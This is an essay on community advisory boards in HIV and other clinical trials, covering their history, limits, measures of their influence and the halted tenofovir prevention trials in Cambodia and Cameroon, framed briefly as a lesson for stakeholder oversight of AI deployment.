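# Community advisory boards in clinical research and what they teach about stakeholder oversight of AI

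## What community advisory boards are and how their influence can be judged

A community advisory board (CAB) is a standing group of people from the population a medical study affects. Its members advise the researchers, but their advice is usually not binding. The boards grew out of the AIDS activism of the 1980s, and researchers working on malaria, tuberculosis, heart disease and diabetes have since set up their own. A board's host is the organisation whose work it comments on, which is a trial site or hospital in medicine and a city or company elsewhere.

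People compare clinical trials with the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) systems because both can expose people to a product whose effects nobody fully knows yet. Deployment here means putting a system into use on real people, and it includes later updates. In both settings, specialists at the organization in charge know far more about the product than the people who live with the results. Cities, technology companies and hospitals have begun to ask residents, patients or outside experts to comment on AI systems. Medicine has more than thirty years of experience with groups of this kind, although a trial follows a fixed plan and a deployed AI system may keep changing.

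### A board at work

Mwinga and Moodley (2015), in *Engaging with Community Advisory Boards (CABs) in Lusaka Zambia*, interviewed eight research staff and six board members from eight studies. Five of the boards had five members each, and one had 42. For four of the studies, a single research group advertised for members and interviewed the applicants, while other teams mostly turned to existing bodies such as neighbourhood health committees. The teams trained the members, refunded their travel and gave them T-shirts, gum boots and umbrellas, but paid no stipends. Membership also carried risks. One member lost his house to arson after a rumour that the study was connected to Satanism.

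Boards differ in how often they meet. *The Diet Guidelines*, the published plan for an American trial of diets for preventing diabetes, describes a board of five people from local health, religious and nutrition organisations. The board met every three months, and three members were still active at the end. *An mHealth App–Based Social Capital Intervention (PrEP US NoW)* describes an American project on HIV prevention among young Black men from sexual minorities, whose eight-member board met at least monthly for an hour. Two members led the discussion, sometimes with no investigator present.

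The NIAID Division of AIDS is the part of the US National Institutes of Health responsible for HIV research. In its *Recommendations for Community Engagement in HIV/AIDS Research* (2025), it expects board members to review study plans, informed consent arrangements and related documents. Members may put questions and objections directly to the research staff, report rumours, and propose their own research topics. They should volunteer "without expectation of rewards or monetary gain", although the division wants sites to budget for their transport, child care and interpreters.

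### Who decides about a trial

A board advises the people who make decisions about a trial, or their staff. The sponsor, often a drug company or a public funder, is responsible for starting and financing the trial, and the investigators run it at the clinics. The study follows a protocol, a written plan, fixed before anyone enrols, that sets out what the study will test, who may take part, what will happen to them and how the statisticians will analyse the results. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), must approve the protocol before the study starts. These committees usually have lay members, who are not scientists, not affiliated with the institution, or both. If the study tests an unapproved drug, it generally also needs the drug regulator's permission to begin, and the regulator later decides whether the drug may go on sale.

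Each of these consents is an approval point, where work cannot lawfully or practically proceed unless someone agrees. A CAB normally controls none of them. ICH (2025), a council of regulators and industry associations, sets the international standard for drug trials. According to CT Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*, the standard's first annex covers the responsibilities of the ethics committee, the investigator and the sponsor.

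The American diet trial separated safety monitoring from community advice. Three researchers from the same institution, who had no part in the study, formed a safety monitoring board. They received a detailed report every six months, learned immediately of any serious harm, and advised the lead investigator each year on whether to continue. The CAB advised on recruiting participants, keeping them in the trial and delivering the programme.

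When a board is consulted matters as much as who listens to it. *Good participatory practice guidelines for biomedical HIV prevention trials* (2011), written by the United Nations AIDS programme (UNAIDS) and the advocacy group AVAC, calls on research teams to give local people draft protocols and time to comment. But it acknowledges that when a trial runs in several countries, a central group may do most of the drafting. A local board then talks to local investigators who did not write the protocol and may have no authority to change it. As a partial remedy, the team can record the board's recommendations and send them to the committees that review the protocol, even if those committees do not ask for them. The NIAID Division of AIDS goes further and considers involvement in drafting meaningful only when a community member formally sits on the team that writes the protocol.

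### Tokenism, capture, the expertise gap and influence

Tokenism means including people for appearance without giving them a real chance to affect decisions. Boards can see this in how researchers respond to their suggestions. A board member in Lusaka said the researchers would answer that "it is too late to change the study". The researchers may have meant well, but a board has little influence if its review starts after the deadline for changes.

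A board is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the host or funder it should check. *Community Engagement and Collaboration between Researchers and Community Stakeholders*, on malaria and schistosomiasis projects in rural South Africa, quotes a headman who said that the board assures residents they will come to no harm and added, "We always remind them to cooperate". He describes a board that speaks to residents on the researchers' behalf, although boards are usually justified as representing the community. His remark alone does not prove capture, since the projects may well have been harmless.

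The expertise gap is the difference in technical knowledge between board members and the specialists whose work they judge. A social scientist in Lusaka recalled members who could not fully understand a study even when staff explained it in their own language, and who then passed distorted facts on to their neighbours.

Influence means a change in the host's decision that can be traced to what the board said. One Lusaka board member noticed that a clinic's layout gave patients no confidentiality during interviews, and the study team changed it after the member pointed this out. The specialists had worked in those rooms without acting on the problem, so they lacked knowledge too.

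### Arnstein's ladder

Much of the vocabulary for criticising advisory bodies goes back to an essay on American urban programmes. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation, and she sorted the forms of participation she had seen by how much power citizens had over the result. Her ladder has eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's grouping |
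|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation: officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the citizens |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism: citizens hear, speak and advise, and officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power: citizens negotiate as partners, hold most of the seats, or manage the programme |

In one of her examples, Black representatives at a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, objected that the city planned four playgrounds for the white district and two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical account of land prices and available plots, which most residents did not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. In a contrasting example from Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money, rewrote the section on their own role, and won five of eleven seats on the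 policy committee and a budget for their own staff.

Arnstein knew the scheme was crude and wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the political scientist Fung (2006) raises the more serious objection that the ladder merges a measure of how much influence people have with a judgement about how much they ought to have. He argues that in some settings a consultative role suits members of the public better than full control. Medical research supplies a reason for this view. Mwinga and Moodley want boards to join earlier, while researchers are still designing the study, but worry that a board so closely involved will look like part of the study team and lose the independence that made its opinion valuable. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, add that a scale based only on power ignores the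 different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring.

Another difficulty is that nearly all CABs advise but do not decide, so the ladder places them among the token forms whether the host ignores their advice or follows all of it. Yet in one of Arnstein's own cases, planners changed their plan after consultation, a token form on the fourth rung. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead.

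### Three purposes, and why one is a poor guide to the others

People set up boards for different reasons. Fregonese (2018), in *Community involvement in biomedical research conducted in the global health context*, gives three arguments for involving communities: it adds protection beyond ethics review and individual consent, it makes studies more efficient, and it builds trust and shows respect. Another well-known list, which MacQueen, Bhan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating community engagement in global health research*, take from earlier work by Dickert and Sugarman, has protection, benefits, legitimacy and shared responsibility. For judging a board, three purposes are worth keeping apart:

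- **Protecting participants.** The board spots risks, burdens or unfair terms that the researchers missed, and gets them removed.
- **Making a decision legitimate.** The people who bear the consequences have good reason to accept the decision as fair, including those who would have decided otherwise. This asks for more than trust, because people can trust a process that gives them no say.
- **Helping the study run.** The board explains the research, calms rumours, and helps the team find participants and keep them.

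All 14 people interviewed in Lusaka named informing the community about the study as part of the board's role. Three of the six board members also named protecting participants' interests, as did one of the eight researchers who worked with them. The sample is tiny, and people answering an open question about a role may leave out what they take for granted, but the board members still thought of protection much more readily than the researchers did.

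Hosts want smooth recruitment, and enrolment is easy to count. But it is weak evidence for the other two purposes because it can rise for opposite reasons. A board may have got the team to repair a study that deserved distrust, or it may have persuaded people to drop their distrust while the team repaired nothing. And if a board persuaded researchers to abandon a dangerous trial, it would have given the best protection possible, yet enrolment would be zero. The Lusaka interviews illustrate the problem. A social scientist on one study reported that recruitment and retention improved once the board began its work, but in all eight studies the board arrived after the protocol existed.

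The practical and ethical purposes overlap. Better confidentiality in a clinic protects patients and probably also keeps them coming back, and *A realist review of community engagement with health research* notes that the two kinds of goal can be hard to tell apart in practice. But the usual measures do little to separate them. The "indicators of success" that the NIAID Division of AIDS suggests include the number of community events, a mission statement, meetings with research staff and coverage in the local press. A board could score well on all of these without having changed a protocol. In 2015, MacQueen and colleagues also found that most evaluations across the wider field looked at the process of engagement and its contribution to carrying out the research, and that no widely available tool tested whether particular practices led to more ethical results.

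### Four questions and four grades

Four questions are a better guide to a board's influence than its title and mission statement, which reveal little. The questions apply equally to a village health committee and to a panel at a software company.

1. **Who chose the members, and who paid them?** In all eight Lusaka studies the research team had a hand in deciding what the membership should look like, and it also provided the travel money. Fregonese points to a stronger form of dependence, in places where the researchers are also the main source of scarce drugs, tests or care.
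2. **What did they see, and when?** A full draft protocol gives members something to object to. A summary of an approved one mostly gives them something to explain to others.
3. **What power did they have?** A veto is the clearest kind. Fung distinguishes several weaker ones, among them the ability to move officials indirectly by stirring public opinion, which a group can have without any formal authority.
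4. **What changed because of them?**

Answers to the last question fall into four grades, according to what the host did with the advice.

| Grade | What the host did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice recorded | Wrote it down | Minutes that list a board's recommendations |
| Advice answered | Told the board what it would do, and why | Lusaka researchers replying that it was too late |
| Detail changed | Went ahead, but differently | The clinic that changed its layout for confidentiality |
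| Decision to proceed changed | Stopped, postponed or replaced the work | Denver's planners giving up consumer education |

The third grade covers a wide range of changes. *Community-informed trial design and implementation to optimize recruitment and retention* reports that in Ugandan trials on rheumatic heart disease, the boards' advice led to more radio publicity, better-worded messages to parents, and demonstrations for caregivers at enrolment. These changes mostly concern how the researchers presented the trials to families. A change to the risks participants run, or to the care they receive afterwards, would earn the same grade but matter far more, so we also need to ask which detail changed and who benefited.

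Tracing a change to a board also requires records. UNAIDS wants teams to keep written notes of recommendations, the action taken on each, and any unresolved issues. An outsider can then compare the drafts from before and after the meeting. Otherwise, the evidence is usually the memory of people who have a stake in the answer. The story about the Lusaka clinic, for example, comes from a study manager, although it is specific enough to be believable.

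Even good records miss some influence. Researchers who expect a board to object may drop a bad idea before the board hears of it. A board may also rightly request no changes to a sound protocol. A high grade does not show that the advice was good, since a board can persuade researchers to drop a study that would have helped the people it represents.

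## Boards attached to US-funded HIV trials

Community advisory boards began in HIV research funded by the US government. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), through its Division of AIDS, funds networks of clinics and laboratories that run trials to a common plan, and it requires community involvement as a condition of funding. The first board came out of a conflict in which activists already had some power over the researchers.

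### How activists won their seats

In 1983, people with AIDS issued the Denver Principles, which claimed a role for them in decisions about their care. The NIAID Division of AIDS now lists the statement among the foundations of its advice on community advisory boards. But when NIAID founded its first network, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, in 1987, nobody from the affected communities had a seat. This account comes from Community Partners' *Recommendations for Community Involvement in National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (2009), a guide by community representatives from the trial networks. It combines a chronology with recollections by people who took part.

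The network concentrated on drugs that attack HIV itself, such as AZT. Activists led by the protest group ACT UP wanted it to test drugs already on the market that might prevent or treat opportunistic infections, which take hold once HIV has weakened the immune system. These infections were killing people with AIDS.

In San Francisco, the dispute was over the design of an early AZT trial. Researchers randomly assigned participants to receive AZT or a placebo. Some participants guessed from the side effects who had the real drug, and shared their pills with friends who seemed to be on placebo. A trial cannot show whether a drug works if the comparison group is taking it too, so others objected that sharing could spoil the trial and harm the many people with AIDS who were not in it. Steve Morin, then an aide to Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, recalled in 2006 that the pill-sharing led to tense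 meetings between researchers and activists, and eventually to a board. He was recalling events from many years before, but his account makes sense because the researchers needed the participants' cooperation to get a usable answer.

ACT UP members went to a network meeting uninvited in 1989. In 1990 the group held a mass protest at the headquarters of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent body. That year the network invited activists to its annual meeting, and they formed the Community Constituency Group, the first network board. More than 20 activists joined the network's committees, including the executive committee.

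According to Richard Jefferys's history of trial directories in the guide, a New York directory listed 13 of the network's trials of treatments for opportunistic infections in the winter of 1990 and 21 three years later. The increase fits what the activists had asked for. But the counts are a rough measure, and they don't show how much of the increase came from the board's work rather than the protests or medical advances that might have brought new trials anyway.

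### When boards became compulsory

Published accounts disagree about when the US government began to require boards. Mwinga and Moodley write that NIH first mandated them in 1987, and cite a 2008 article about another project. Zhao, Fitzpatrick and colleagues give the same year in *Forming and implementing community advisory boards in low- and middle-income countries*. But according to the chronology in Community Partners, NIAID founded the network in 1987 and did not require a board at each trial site until 1996. The NIAID Division of AIDS also dates the site requirement to 1996. Both accounts that give 1996 were written much later, but they come from the funder and from people who worked inside its networks. The earlier date is also hard to reconcile with activists turning up uninvited in 1989.

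It is less clear whether the networks themselves had to have boards. The 2009 guide describes a board as a condition of every network's award. According to the division's 2025 recommendations, a network applying for funds had to present a plan for working with the community and show that it had succeeded, and most networks chose to do this through a board.

The requirement to have a board is a funder's condition, so it applies only to trials that the funder pays for. No law in Zambia required boards when Mwinga and Moodley searched the files of a Lusaka ethics committee. Of the 19 studies they identified that had gone ahead, eight had no board.

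### Site, network and cross-network boards

The system has three levels. A site board advises the staff of one clinic or research centre. A network board has representatives from many sites, and its members can join the teams that write protocols and the scientific committees that choose research topics. Community Partners, which the Division of AIDS created in 2007, works across all the networks. In 2009 its representatives also sat with the networks' lead investigators and with a group of experts who advised NIAID on which studies should proceed.

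Researchers in Chiang Mai, Thailand, set up a board around 1999 for an HIV vaccine trial. Its members met every other month, mostly to discuss protocols and consent forms that international teams had already approved. Representation at the network level is meant to involve community members before a plan is finished, but it involves only the few who serve at that level.

CABs also see less than the specialists once a trial is under way. The 2025 recommendations ask site staff to share summaries of the independent safety monitoring board's reports with the CAB. With these summaries, the CAB can follow the trial's progress but cannot check the monitors' judgement.

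The 2009 guide had a chapter on developing the protocol. It called for board members to record how protocols had changed in response to their concerns, such as by requiring fewer tests for participants or changing the rules on who could join. The guide also called for the Division of AIDS to evaluate networks on community involvement. The 2025 edition focuses on site boards and has no such chapter, although it still calls for community members on protocol teams. According to a closing note, the editors omitted sections to make the document more practical, and the content has not changed significantly. However, the record of changed protocols was the 2009 guide's most useful measure of the boards' influence.

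### What researchers have counted

The largest review, *Stakeholder engagement to inform HIV clinical trials* (Day, Blumberg and colleagues, 2018), covers much more than boards. It includes 108 studies in which researchers sought advice on HIV trials from anyone with a stake in them. The reviewers assigned each study to one or more of the trial stages in the UNAIDS guidelines, based on which stages the advice was for.

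| Stage of the trial | Studies | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the research question | 15 | 13.9% |
| Writing the protocol | 49 | 45.4% |
| Recruitment | 47 | 43.5% |
| Enrolment and consent | 13 | 12.0% |
| Follow-up | 17 | 15.7% |
| Results | 3 | 2.8% |
| Telling people the results | 11 | 10.2% |

The figure for protocols counts studies in which researchers wanted advice, whether or not they took it. The category is broad, including 15 studies in which researchers sought help with tools such as questionnaires and teaching materials, and 14 in which they asked how best to engage the community. The most common purpose in the review, with 29 studies, was to understand what affects recruitment. Of the three studies on results, two dealt with arrangements after the trial, such as access to the medicine, and one with interpreting the findings.

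Only 24 of the 108 studies used a community advisory board. Interviews and focus groups were more common. In 67 studies, the trial was hypothetical or had not yet begun, so the advice could not yet have changed it. Day and colleagues found that 29 of the other 41 discussed how the advice affected the trial. The remaining 12 could have reported whether the advice had any effect but did not.

Zhao and colleagues mapped the published research on community advisory boards in a 2019 scoping review. They found 83 publications describing 88 boards in poorer and middle-income countries, 53 of them concerned with HIV. Thirty-four publications reported some influence on informed consent or other ethical matters, but only 14 described a board's achievements in detail. These included better recruitment, clearer consent forms and attention to participants' risks. Most of the publications were reports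 on larger research projects that also mentioned a board, so the researchers were often describing a body they had set up themselves.

*Community Consultation in HIV Prevention Research* (Morin, Maiorana and colleagues, 2003) draws on interviews with 67 board members and research staff at six sites of an American-funded prevention network. Its lead author, Steve Morin, had helped arrange the San Francisco meetings. According to Mwinga and Moodley's summary of the study, the boards followed two models. Those in Thailand and Zimbabwe drew members from across the local community, while those in Peru, Los Angeles and Philadelphia drew them from the at-risk group that the trial was studying. A broad board can bring in officials and local leaders whose support the trial needs, but a narrow one gives more of its seats to people who might take the drug.

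*The role of community advisory boards in community-based HIV clinical trials* (Pancras, Sunguya and colleagues, 2022) is based on ten interviews with researchers and ethics committee members in Tanzania, and three focus groups with 18 board members. The board members described checking consent forms for language and local custom. They also answered rumours, such as the claim that researchers were injecting people with live HIV, and told staff where to find suitable participants. When staff could not trace a missing participant, members asked local leaders where the person had gone. These enquiries help keep a trial's data complete, but they can also reveal to neighbours that someone is in an HIV study.

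The same people were much less sure that a board could protect participants. Researchers and ethics committee members expected it to understand a trial's risks and explain them to the public. One board member said this was hard "because we are not scientists". Yet an ethics committee member recalled arguing with a board that had a completely different view of a study's benefits. People without scientific training can still have an opinion on what a trial ought to give back, and scientists have no special authority on that question.

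Pancras and colleagues conclude that most of the boards' roles seem to aid the research team, although they regard protection as part of the job. Their article gives no specific example of a protocol that a board changed. They had little evidence to draw on, because only one HIV trial board was active at the time and they did not interview the residents it represented.

Evidence on youth boards is similar. AMJ's *How Youth Advisory Boards Inform HIV Research*, an article on a medical news site, summarises a 2026 scoping review by Chima and colleagues in the journal *Sexual Health*. The reviewers found ten published studies from five countries and added reflections from young people involved in five other projects. Several studies described concrete changes to a study's design or content after young people gave their views, but none formally evaluated the engagement. The young people's reflections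 sometimes suggested that they had more say than the published articles showed, so such articles may understate influence as well as exaggerate it.

### Cases in which something changed

The best collection of examples is in the 2009 guide. Community Partners asked members and staff for their experiences and published nine accounts, with a warning that the contributors do not represent all sites. The request also favoured good news, because Community Partners asked what boards had done to support trials and which stories would inspire others to do the same.

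The clearest change to a protocol comes from Chiang Mai. Researchers there were helping to plan a trial of whether Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence, could prevent HIV among people who inject drugs. In October 2005 they presented the idea at two half-day public forums and invited the members of a board on substance abuse. Someone asked what would happen to participants when the study ended, and people there suggested giving the drug free to those who still needed it. The protocol later included this, and the manufacturer, Reckitt Benckiser, agreed to it. Two board members and a member of one of the board's working groups wrote the account within two years. They were insiders, but they name the trial, the date and the company, and an outsider could check the protocol. Credit is harder to assign, because drug users in Bangkok had separately made the same suggestion. On the four-grade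 scale this is a changed detail, though it could matter a lot to someone whose treatment would otherwise have stopped.

In a second case, from the late 1990s, parents in the network for children with HIV noticed depression, aggression and learning problems among their children, and wondered whether the virus or the drugs were responsible. Doctors told some of them that chronically ill children had grown up with special treatment and had not learned to control themselves. The network's investigators saw no scientific basis for research, and its leaders turned down a request for a day-long meeting with other institutes. In February 2002 the board ranked psychiatric problems among its top three priorities, then gave the leaders a timetable for addressing them. The leaders eventually used contacts the board had made at the National Institute of Mental Health, which helped design and pay for a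 study that enrolled 582 participants at 29 American sites in 2005.

This account is persuasive because it records the refusals as well as the success. The parents spent years pressing an idea that the leaders had already rejected. But some institutes were already developing research on HIV and mental health, so a similar study might have come about without the board. The account also comes from people close to the network's community work and includes no reply from the investigators.

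Knowledge from outside medicine could be just as useful. In an American trial called SMART, one group of participants stopped taking HIV drugs when their immune cell counts allowed it. Many state programmes that paid for these drugs expected patients to fill their prescriptions regularly, so participants who paused treatment might lose their place. A community member who knew the rules pointed this out, and the network obtained agreements to protect these participants. The protocol may not have changed, but the trial became less risky for people who relied on public funds. Claire Rappoport, who recounts this, writes that nobody dropped out or was inconvenienced because of the problem, though she gives no figures.

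In Porto Alegre, Brazil, a board raised more than 25 questions about a trial that had already passed ethical and scientific review. The protocol did not mention the emergency drugs that Brazil's health ministry guarantees to people who may just have been exposed to HIV. According to Julio Barros, a board member, the lead investigator's team assured the board that participants would get these drugs and agreed that board members would attend when participants who could not read gave their consent. The assurance about drugs is only a promise, but the agreement on attendance is a definite change of procedure. That change is contested. Most of the people interviewed in Tanzania did not want board members in the room during consent because they thought it would breach confidentiality.

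In the longest campaign in the collection, community members spent 12 years on a bill of rights for participants in HIV vaccine trials, and the vaccine network approved the document in 2003. Their short, plain statements grew longer when lawyers joined the drafting. The hardest issue was compensation for injury. The network's leaders and the Division of AIDS looked into insurance and even federal legislation, but found no way to guarantee the cover that members wanted. Money and legal liability limited the members' influence. An advisory board has no control over either, and the network apparently had little.

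None of the nine accounts describes a board that stopped or postponed a trial. Community Partners probably would not have collected such a story, given what they asked for, so its absence is weak evidence that boards never do this.

### Money, training and the agenda

Most boards depend on the research teams they advise. Zhao and colleagues could identify the funding source for 34 boards. Fourteen belonged to projects that NIH funded entirely, and only one, in South Africa, relied wholly on domestic money. Although the funder is usually far away, its money tends to reach members through the local research team, which also trains them and calls the meetings.

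The original board at the Chiang Mai site had nothing to contribute to a trial among people who inject drugs, because no member had direct knowledge of injecting. It proposed a separate board on substance abuse. But the new board's first members were the study's own investigators and research staff, and the staff and patients of a drug treatment centre. An investigator on the study led it. The board later admitted a representative of a drug users' network and, as a consultant, a police general who supported treatment. Drug users remained a small minority and took little part in meetings.

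The research institute then set up smaller working groups of current drug users, their relatives and local leaders, and participation improved. In 2008 Apinun Aramrattana, the board's deputy chair, added that two studies by Morin had still found that the people being studied were not actively involved enough. Drug users and investigators agreed that the groups would work better if the drug users set the agenda instead of the investigators, and the site changed its procedures accordingly.

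Mwinga and Moodley suggest boards that serve a whole community and do not depend on any one study. The Tanzanian board comes close because it covers tuberculosis as well as HIV. But it still depends on the research centre that runs the studies. The centre or local government leaders appoint its members, and a member can stay on after three years only by agreement with the centre.

Payment also caused difficulty for the Tanzanian members, who were compensated for their time and travel but received no salary. Residents assumed that anyone on a "board" must be well paid, and some asked members for money. One member explained that a participant who received 15,000 shillings (about $6.50) for transport would imagine that board members earned millions. People then doubted whether members spoke for them or for the researchers. The members still wanted higher allowances. Pancras and colleagues propose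 being open about the sums and calling the body a "group" instead. The new name might correct the false belief about salaries, but the research team would still pay the allowances.

Training can narrow the expertise gap, but the host usually decides what to teach. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, 23 publications reported gaps in scientific knowledge between researchers and the community or its board, and 18 described unequal or unstable power. Some members thought it improper to question a doctor. The 2009 guide recommends teaching members to read and evaluate a protocol, which would help them find faults, whereas lessons on explaining the study to neighbours mainly help them promote it. Greater expertise may also change who joins. The guide's contributors observed that American boards were attracting fewer activists and more professionals, while the treatments under study grew more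 complex.

The boards' funding can also end. All the boards that had worked on HIV trials in Tanzania, except the one still active, broke up when their trials finished, and Pancras and colleagues could not reach the former members. US government decisions can also affect boards at American-funded sites. The August 2025 recommendations still call boards the mainstay of engagement. But they give no figures for what sites spend on boards, so they cannot show how boards fared under the US research funding decisions of 2025 and 2026.

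## The HIV prevention trials halted in Cambodia and Cameroon

In 2004 and 2005, the governments of Cambodia and Cameroon stopped two HIV prevention trials after protests by sex workers and AIDS activists who had no formal role in the research. Both trials tested whether a daily pill could protect people from HIV. Later trials found that it could, if people took it. The protesters helped end research into an effective way to prevent HIV, although several of their complaints were well founded.

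### What the trials tested

The pill was tenofovir, which Gilead Sciences sells as Viread. US regulators licensed it in 2001 to treat people who already had HIV. It had protected monkeys against a related virus, and researchers wanted to know whether it would protect people who took it before they were exposed, an approach called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP.

In Phnom Penh, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of New South Wales planned to enrol 960 HIV-negative female sex workers. Half would take tenofovir for a year and the other half would take a placebo. NIAID and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation paid for the study. Family Health International (FHI), an American non-profit research organisation, used Gates Foundation money for a similar trial in Cameroon, Ghana and Nigeria, and planned to enrol 400 women in each country.

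A trial like this gives an answer only if some participants become infected. *The Trials of Tenofovir* (Hammer and Lundstrom, 2005) cites an American estimate that HIV is transmitted in about one of every 1,000 acts of vaginal intercourse with an infected partner. A trial among women at ordinary risk would therefore have to be enormous. According to *Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate for Prevention of HIV Infection in Women* (Peterson, Taylor and colleagues, 2007), FHI's team needed 30 infections and expected at least five a year per 100 women on placebo. But the team had a duty to give every woman condoms and counselling, which would reduce infections. Activists called this a conflict of interest. Researchers can get around it by enrolling more people, but that costs more.

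### Cambodia: an argument about insurance

The Women's Network for Unity, a Cambodian sex workers' union that claimed 5,000 members, held a press conference about the trial in March 2004, before recruitment began. It wanted full information about the risks, access to the drug if it worked, and treatment for side effects for at least 30 years. It also feared that women who believed the pill protected them would stop using condoms.

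Staff of the national HIV centre had held information meetings. For *The Slippery Ethics of Third World Drug Trials*, a Cambodia Daily reporter spoke to Sithi Ratana, a 21-year-old who taught local sex workers about HIV and had attended at least two of the meetings. She thought condoms would prevent kidney and liver damage, and that the drug had freed women in another country of AIDS. She was only one person, but she knew more about the trial than most of her peers, and other women were likely to learn about it from her.

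Kimberly Page Shafer, a lead investigator, told the newspaper that participants would receive medical care, but that a 30-year guarantee could be an "undue inducement", an offer so generous that people would ignore the risks. Hammer and Lundstrom reply that the press often made the demand sound like lifetime health insurance, when the union had asked only for cover against harm from the study. Under international ethics guidelines, injured participants were already supposed to receive free treatment. Hammer and Lundstrom compare the demand to a warranty, which a seller who is sure of a product can afford to offer.

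The inducement argument is weak against the narrower demand, because treating an injury only makes up for a loss. Page Shafer's other objection, cost, is more serious. Covering rare side effects might have been cheap, but it would have been hard to prove decades later that a year of pills had caused someone's kidney disease.

The researchers promised participants a free two-year supply of the drug if it worked, and a reduced price for Cambodia of about $1 a day. Page Shafer also described plans for a clinic to treat women who became infected. But when the HIV news service aidsmap published *Cambodian study of tenofovir for HIV prevention halted, PM cites `human rights`*, NIAID had failed for 48 hours to tell the service what care those women could expect.

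In July 2004, protesters covered Gilead's stand at the International AIDS Conference in Bangkok with fake blood and forced it to close. In early August, Prime Minister Hun Sen halted the trial before any participant had taken a pill and declared that "Cambodia is not a trash bin country".

Mary Fanning, a NIAID official, later admitted mistakes, according to aidsmap's *IAS*, a report on a 2005 International AIDS Society conference. She said community groups had not known where to take their concerns, and that there should have been more discussion of treatment for women who became infected. Her admission is good evidence that the consultation fell short, because it comes from the funder.

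### Cameroon: who would treat the women who became infected

FHI's trial began in Douala in June 2004. The next month, Act Up-Paris, the French branch of the protest movement, demanded that it stop at once. The group objected in *Tenofovir inethical trial* (2004) that five counsellors and one doctor were too few for 400 women, that participants had no female condoms, and that nobody had guaranteed HIV drugs to those who became infected. REDS, a Cameroonian group concerned with ethics in HIV research, had similar complaints. Its head, Calice Talom, said in VOA's *Cameroon Activists Want Protection of Drug Test Victims* that people had treated the group's early warnings as a joke.

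The complaint about treatment has the best support. A documentary on the French channel France 2 covered it in January 2005, and the reporter, Eric Colomer, defended the film in France 2's *Réponse au communiqué du Ministère de la Santé camerounais* (2005). He wrote that the volunteers' form stated twice that the organisers would not pay for their care if they became infected. The chair of the national ethics committee, which had approved the trial, was surprised to hear this. The Swiss branch of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had offered to treat the women, but only after discovering that nobody else would.

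Colomer was defending his own work, but FHI's statements are largely consistent with what he said. According to aidsmap's *Cameroon study of tenofovir for HIV prevention suspended*, FHI's staff would refer infected women to local services and help them look for money. FHI had already enrolled all 400 women while it was still seeking approval for a second study that would provide up to 36 months of advanced care.

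The evidence on counselling is mixed. Across the three countries, Peterson and colleagues found that reported condom use rose from 52% at screening to an average of 92% during the trial. Women may have told staff what they thought staff wanted to hear, and a pregnancy rate of 52 per 100 women a year suggests that unprotected sex was common. But the infection rate in the placebo group was about half what the team had expected. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that researchers wanted women to become infected, though it does not settle whether five counsellors were enough.

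Activists also said that the consent forms were in English, which many participants could not read. Peterson and colleagues write that every woman consented in her preferred language, and that staff read the form aloud to those who could not read.

The documentary prompted the health ministry to send auditors to the site on 3 February 2005, and the minister suspended the trial the same day. An inquiry that reported later that month dismissed rumours that staff had injected women with HIV and recommended that the trial resume once FHI had fixed some administrative problems, according to *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Singh and Mills, 2005). The ministry agreed, according to The Advocate's *Cameroon will resume Viread HIV prevention trials* (2005). But the women never restarted the pills. In August, FHI abandoned the trial, citing continued opposition and the government's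 hold (The Advocate, 2005). FHI also said that the five women who had contracted HIV would have long-term access to treatment.

The trial's local head, Anderson Doh, had called the ministry's concerns mainly administrative. Yet he co-wrote the 2007 report, which gives long-term care for infected women as the primary reason for the suspension.

FHI closed its Nigerian trial site early, in March 2005, because staff there kept breaking the protocol even after retraining, not because of protests.

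### Lange and his critics

Joep Lange, an HIV researcher who had co-chaired the Bangkok conference, blamed a small number of activist groups. In *We Must Not Let Protestors Derail Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (2005), he argued that they had taken the international AIDS community hostage through intimidation and uninformed demagogy. He wrote that the investigators had consulted intensively but could not consult every activist group in the world. Because no single organisation could speak for all AIDS activists, researchers might reach agreement with one group and face accusations from another the next day. He had seen this in Bangkok, where some groups ignored agreements on disruption that community representatives had spent hours negotiating. He added that the activists he blamed lived in Paris, far from the people in Nairobi and Phnom Penh who would suffer from the lost research.

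Four MSF staff members in Bangkok replied with a case from Thailand, where the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was sponsoring a tenofovir trial among people who inject drugs. *The Tenofovir Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Trial in Thailand* (Chua, Ford and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Thai Drug Users' Network and an allied treatment group had tried to talk to the investigators since October 2004. The investigators rebuffed several approaches and consulted the groups only at a very late stage. The groups kept to private letters and meetings until March 2005, when *The Lancet* published an editorial on the dispute.

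Their main complaint was that the trial offered bleach for cleaning needles but no sterile needles. Singh and Mills had described this as consistent with Thai policy and pointed out that pharmacies sold needles cheaply. Chua and colleagues answer that police still sometimes used needles as evidence against suspected drug users, who were therefore afraid to buy them. An American rule against federal support for needle exchange, not Thai law, stopped the researchers from handing out needles.

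The groups said they wanted the trial to go ahead. They asked for training for the police, two seats on a committee to oversee prevention and care, and at least two years of tenofovir for participants after the trial. In mid-2005, after accusing the lead investigator of going back on agreements, the drug users' network demanded that he halt or redesign the study.

This reply refutes Lange on Thailand, where the investigators turned away the country's only drug users' organisation. It has little bearing on Cambodia or Cameroon, where FHI could point to preparatory research with local women that had helped it design the consent process and choose where the women would receive care. But the women were answering the researchers' questions, which they could do without ever negotiating the terms of the trials.

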